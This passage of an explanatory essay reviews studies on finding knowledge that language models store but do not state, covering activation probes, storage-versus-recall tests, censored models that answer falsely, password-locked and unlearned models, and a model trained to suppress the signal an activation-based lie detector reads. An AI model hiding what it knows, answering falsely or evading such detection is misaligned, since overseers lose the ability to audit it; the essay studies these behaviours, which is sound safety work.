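In one of their examples, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. The researchers paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones, for eight pairs. The model gave the correct answer the higher probability in three pairs. A simple classifier, trained on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones by the model's activations, ranked the correct answer higher in all eight. It ranked "Volvo Buses" first, which the model never wrote in 1,000 samples.

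The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Internal K was higher than external K for all three, by 40 percent on average, but by 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. Part of the reason is that one of the external scores came from asking the model whether a proposed answer was correct. This score ranked answers better than the model's probability of writing them did, so a tester can find some of the knowledge missing from a model's answers by proposing the answer and asking whether it is correct.

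In 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2 percent when counting only questions where no other wording of the correct answer appeared either and the model gave the answer a probability below 1 percent. If an answer doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, the model is unlikely to write it but may still store it.

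The classifier may have had other clues, though. A model's wrong answers can include people who don't exist, and a classifier might rank a real author's name higher without connecting the author to the book. Repeating the ranking with a model that was never given the facts would show how often the correct answer comes first for such reasons.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) found the same kind of gap using outputs alone, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it. Two followed the order of the article ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). For each question, more than half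 of the model's gradable answers had to be correct.

By this test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they answered without reasoning first. When they reasoned, the models tested recalled 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. Models also did worse on the reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. A free-answer test can therefore miss a fact that a multiple-choice test on the same model would find.

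The definitions of "stored" and "known" widen the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if a model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model passed each question 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would fail at least one of the four for about a quarter of the facts. The preceding article text may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from it. The result is good evidence that an answer can depend heavily on how a tester asks, but weaker evidence that models cannot recall a third of the facts they store.

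### Censored models

Training a model on an artificial secret may leave traces that an ordinary model would not have. An earlier draft of *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* had this problem. Its models with secret words or secrets about gender had trained on little except their secrets, so their activations were biased towards the secret, and reading the secret words from activations worked unrealistically well. The researchers then retrained the models with at least ten times as much unrelated conversation.

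Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, avoided the problem by testing models that were not built for such research. Several openly available models from Chinese developers withhold information about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They refuse some questions and answer others falsely, but occasionally they answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers would contain. They drew these facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and used a different model to verify them.

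Casademunt and colleagues collected ten answers to each question and counted a fact as revealed if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking revealed 26 percent of the facts in its normal state. It revealed 73 percent after further training that rewarded honesty on subjects unrelated to the censored topics. Because that training could not have taught the model the missing facts, the researchers conclude that the facts came from the model's own knowledge.

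The design satisfies the second premise unusually well, but the third is less secure. GPT-4.1-mini's results indicate how many of the facts a well-informed model reveals, but not how many an uninformed model would guess, and some are easy to guess. One question asks which symbols people in China use to remember Tiananmen, and the listed facts include candles, the Goddess of Democracy and the image of Tank Man. Someone who had never heard of the protests might suggest candles, but would be very unlikely to name Tank Man. Counting only facts that are hard to guess would support the conclusion better than the overall 73 percent. Still, guessing is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 26 to 73 percent, since the model could have guessed candles before the training too.

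The researchers also asked the censored models to judge their own answers, which were presented as another model's. The models' accuracy came close to that of GPT-4.1-mini. This suggests that they recognise many of their own falsehoods, but it does not show that they could supply the truth because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, a model can tell that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

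### Reading the answer from activations

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) tries to identify the right answer in a model that refuses to give it. The method is modeled on a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect reacts more strongly to the true one. Dingeto uses the options of a multiple-choice question in place of the crime details, and looks for a pattern in the model's activations instead of a physical reaction.

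To find the pattern, Dingeto takes questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, he subtracts the average activations at the wrong options from the activations at the right option, and then averages these differences over all the questions. The result is a direction w. For a new question, each option j gets the score

r_j = x_j · w,

where x_j is the list of activations at the last token of the option and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The option with the highest score is the one that the model is taken to recognise.

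Dingeto told eight models to contradict what they knew. The reading identified the correct option in 70 to 87 percent of questions whose answers they knew and 28 to 40 percent of the others. Chance was 25 percent. Adding the direction to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. The model therefore uses the signal to some extent when it answers.

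The next table compares models that hide answers with models that have undergone unlearning. A "locked" model answers correctly only after it receives a password. Circuit breaking is training that disrupts the activations behind unwanted answers. RMU and NPO are the unlearning methods from the tests with repeated samples.

| Model | Treatment | Correct option identified (%) | Same, for unknown questions (%) |
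|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer wrongly | 85 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Locked | 93 | about 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breaking | 90 | about 30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 36 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 38 | 35 |

Before unlearning, the reading was right 85 percent of the time for both Gemma and Qwen. Dingeto concludes that the reading distinguishes a model that will not answer from one that cannot. A third model, zephyr-7b-beta, supports this conclusion less clearly, because its score fell from 91 percent to only 46 percent after unlearning with RMU and 51 percent with NPO.

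The result does not establish the abstract's stronger claim that unlearning removes the knowledge. RMU scrambles the same activations that the method reads, so the signal would disappear even if the parameters still stored the facts. Dingeto acknowledges that others have restored some unlearned knowledge with light further training, and he counts a fact as erased when prompts, passwords and triggers fail to bring the answer back. By that definition, a fact may count as erased even if the model still stores it. The activation reading also does not distinguish an erased fact from one the model never learned.

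The method can also miss knowledge that a model has. Dingeto trained a model both to hide answers and to suppress the signal that the method measures. The signal fell to the level seen for questions whose answers the model did not know, although the model still answered 71 percent of questions correctly when given its trigger. He recommends the method only for models that have not been trained to evade it.

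### What outputs and activations each miss

Dingeto also compared how well the two sources of evidence distinguish questions where a model hides the answer from questions where it doesn't know it. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen hidden answer ranks above a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

| Model | Activations (%) | Outputs (%) | Both (%) |
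|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly | 71.8 | 64.5 | not tested |
| Locked | 89.2 | 84.5 | 92.9 |
| Circuit breaking | 84.8 | 86.0 | 89.9 |

Activations do slightly better than output probabilities in two cases and slightly worse in one. The locked and circuit-broken models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, so their output probabilities already looked unusual. The advantage of activations grows when a model hides an answer confidently, and combining the two works best.

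Activation readings can miss content that the model isn't using at the time. In the October 2025 study by Cywiński and colleagues, readings were less successful when someone asked for the secret outright than when the model was giving hints. They explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret. Output tests did better on two of the three kinds of secret because they made the model use the secret to complete a sentence.

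Dingeto's method also requires a list of candidate answers. When a question has no options, he builds the list from the model's own samples, so an answer like "Volvo Buses", which never appeared in 1,000 samples, would not be on it. The tester must have access to the model's activations as well, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Output tests need no such access, and a leak in an output is also direct evidence that a user could obtain the content. However, they find only what the chosen constraint allows the model to write. When the two kinds of test disagree, a positive result that exceeds the control's deserves more weight than a negative one, since a test can miss content in many ways. Suppose a reading identifies the date of the Leeds factory closure far more reliably in the tested model than in a control model, but the date never appears in any output. This may satisfy a company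 that wants to keep the date from its customers, at least for now, but a developer who promised to erase the date has not yet done so.
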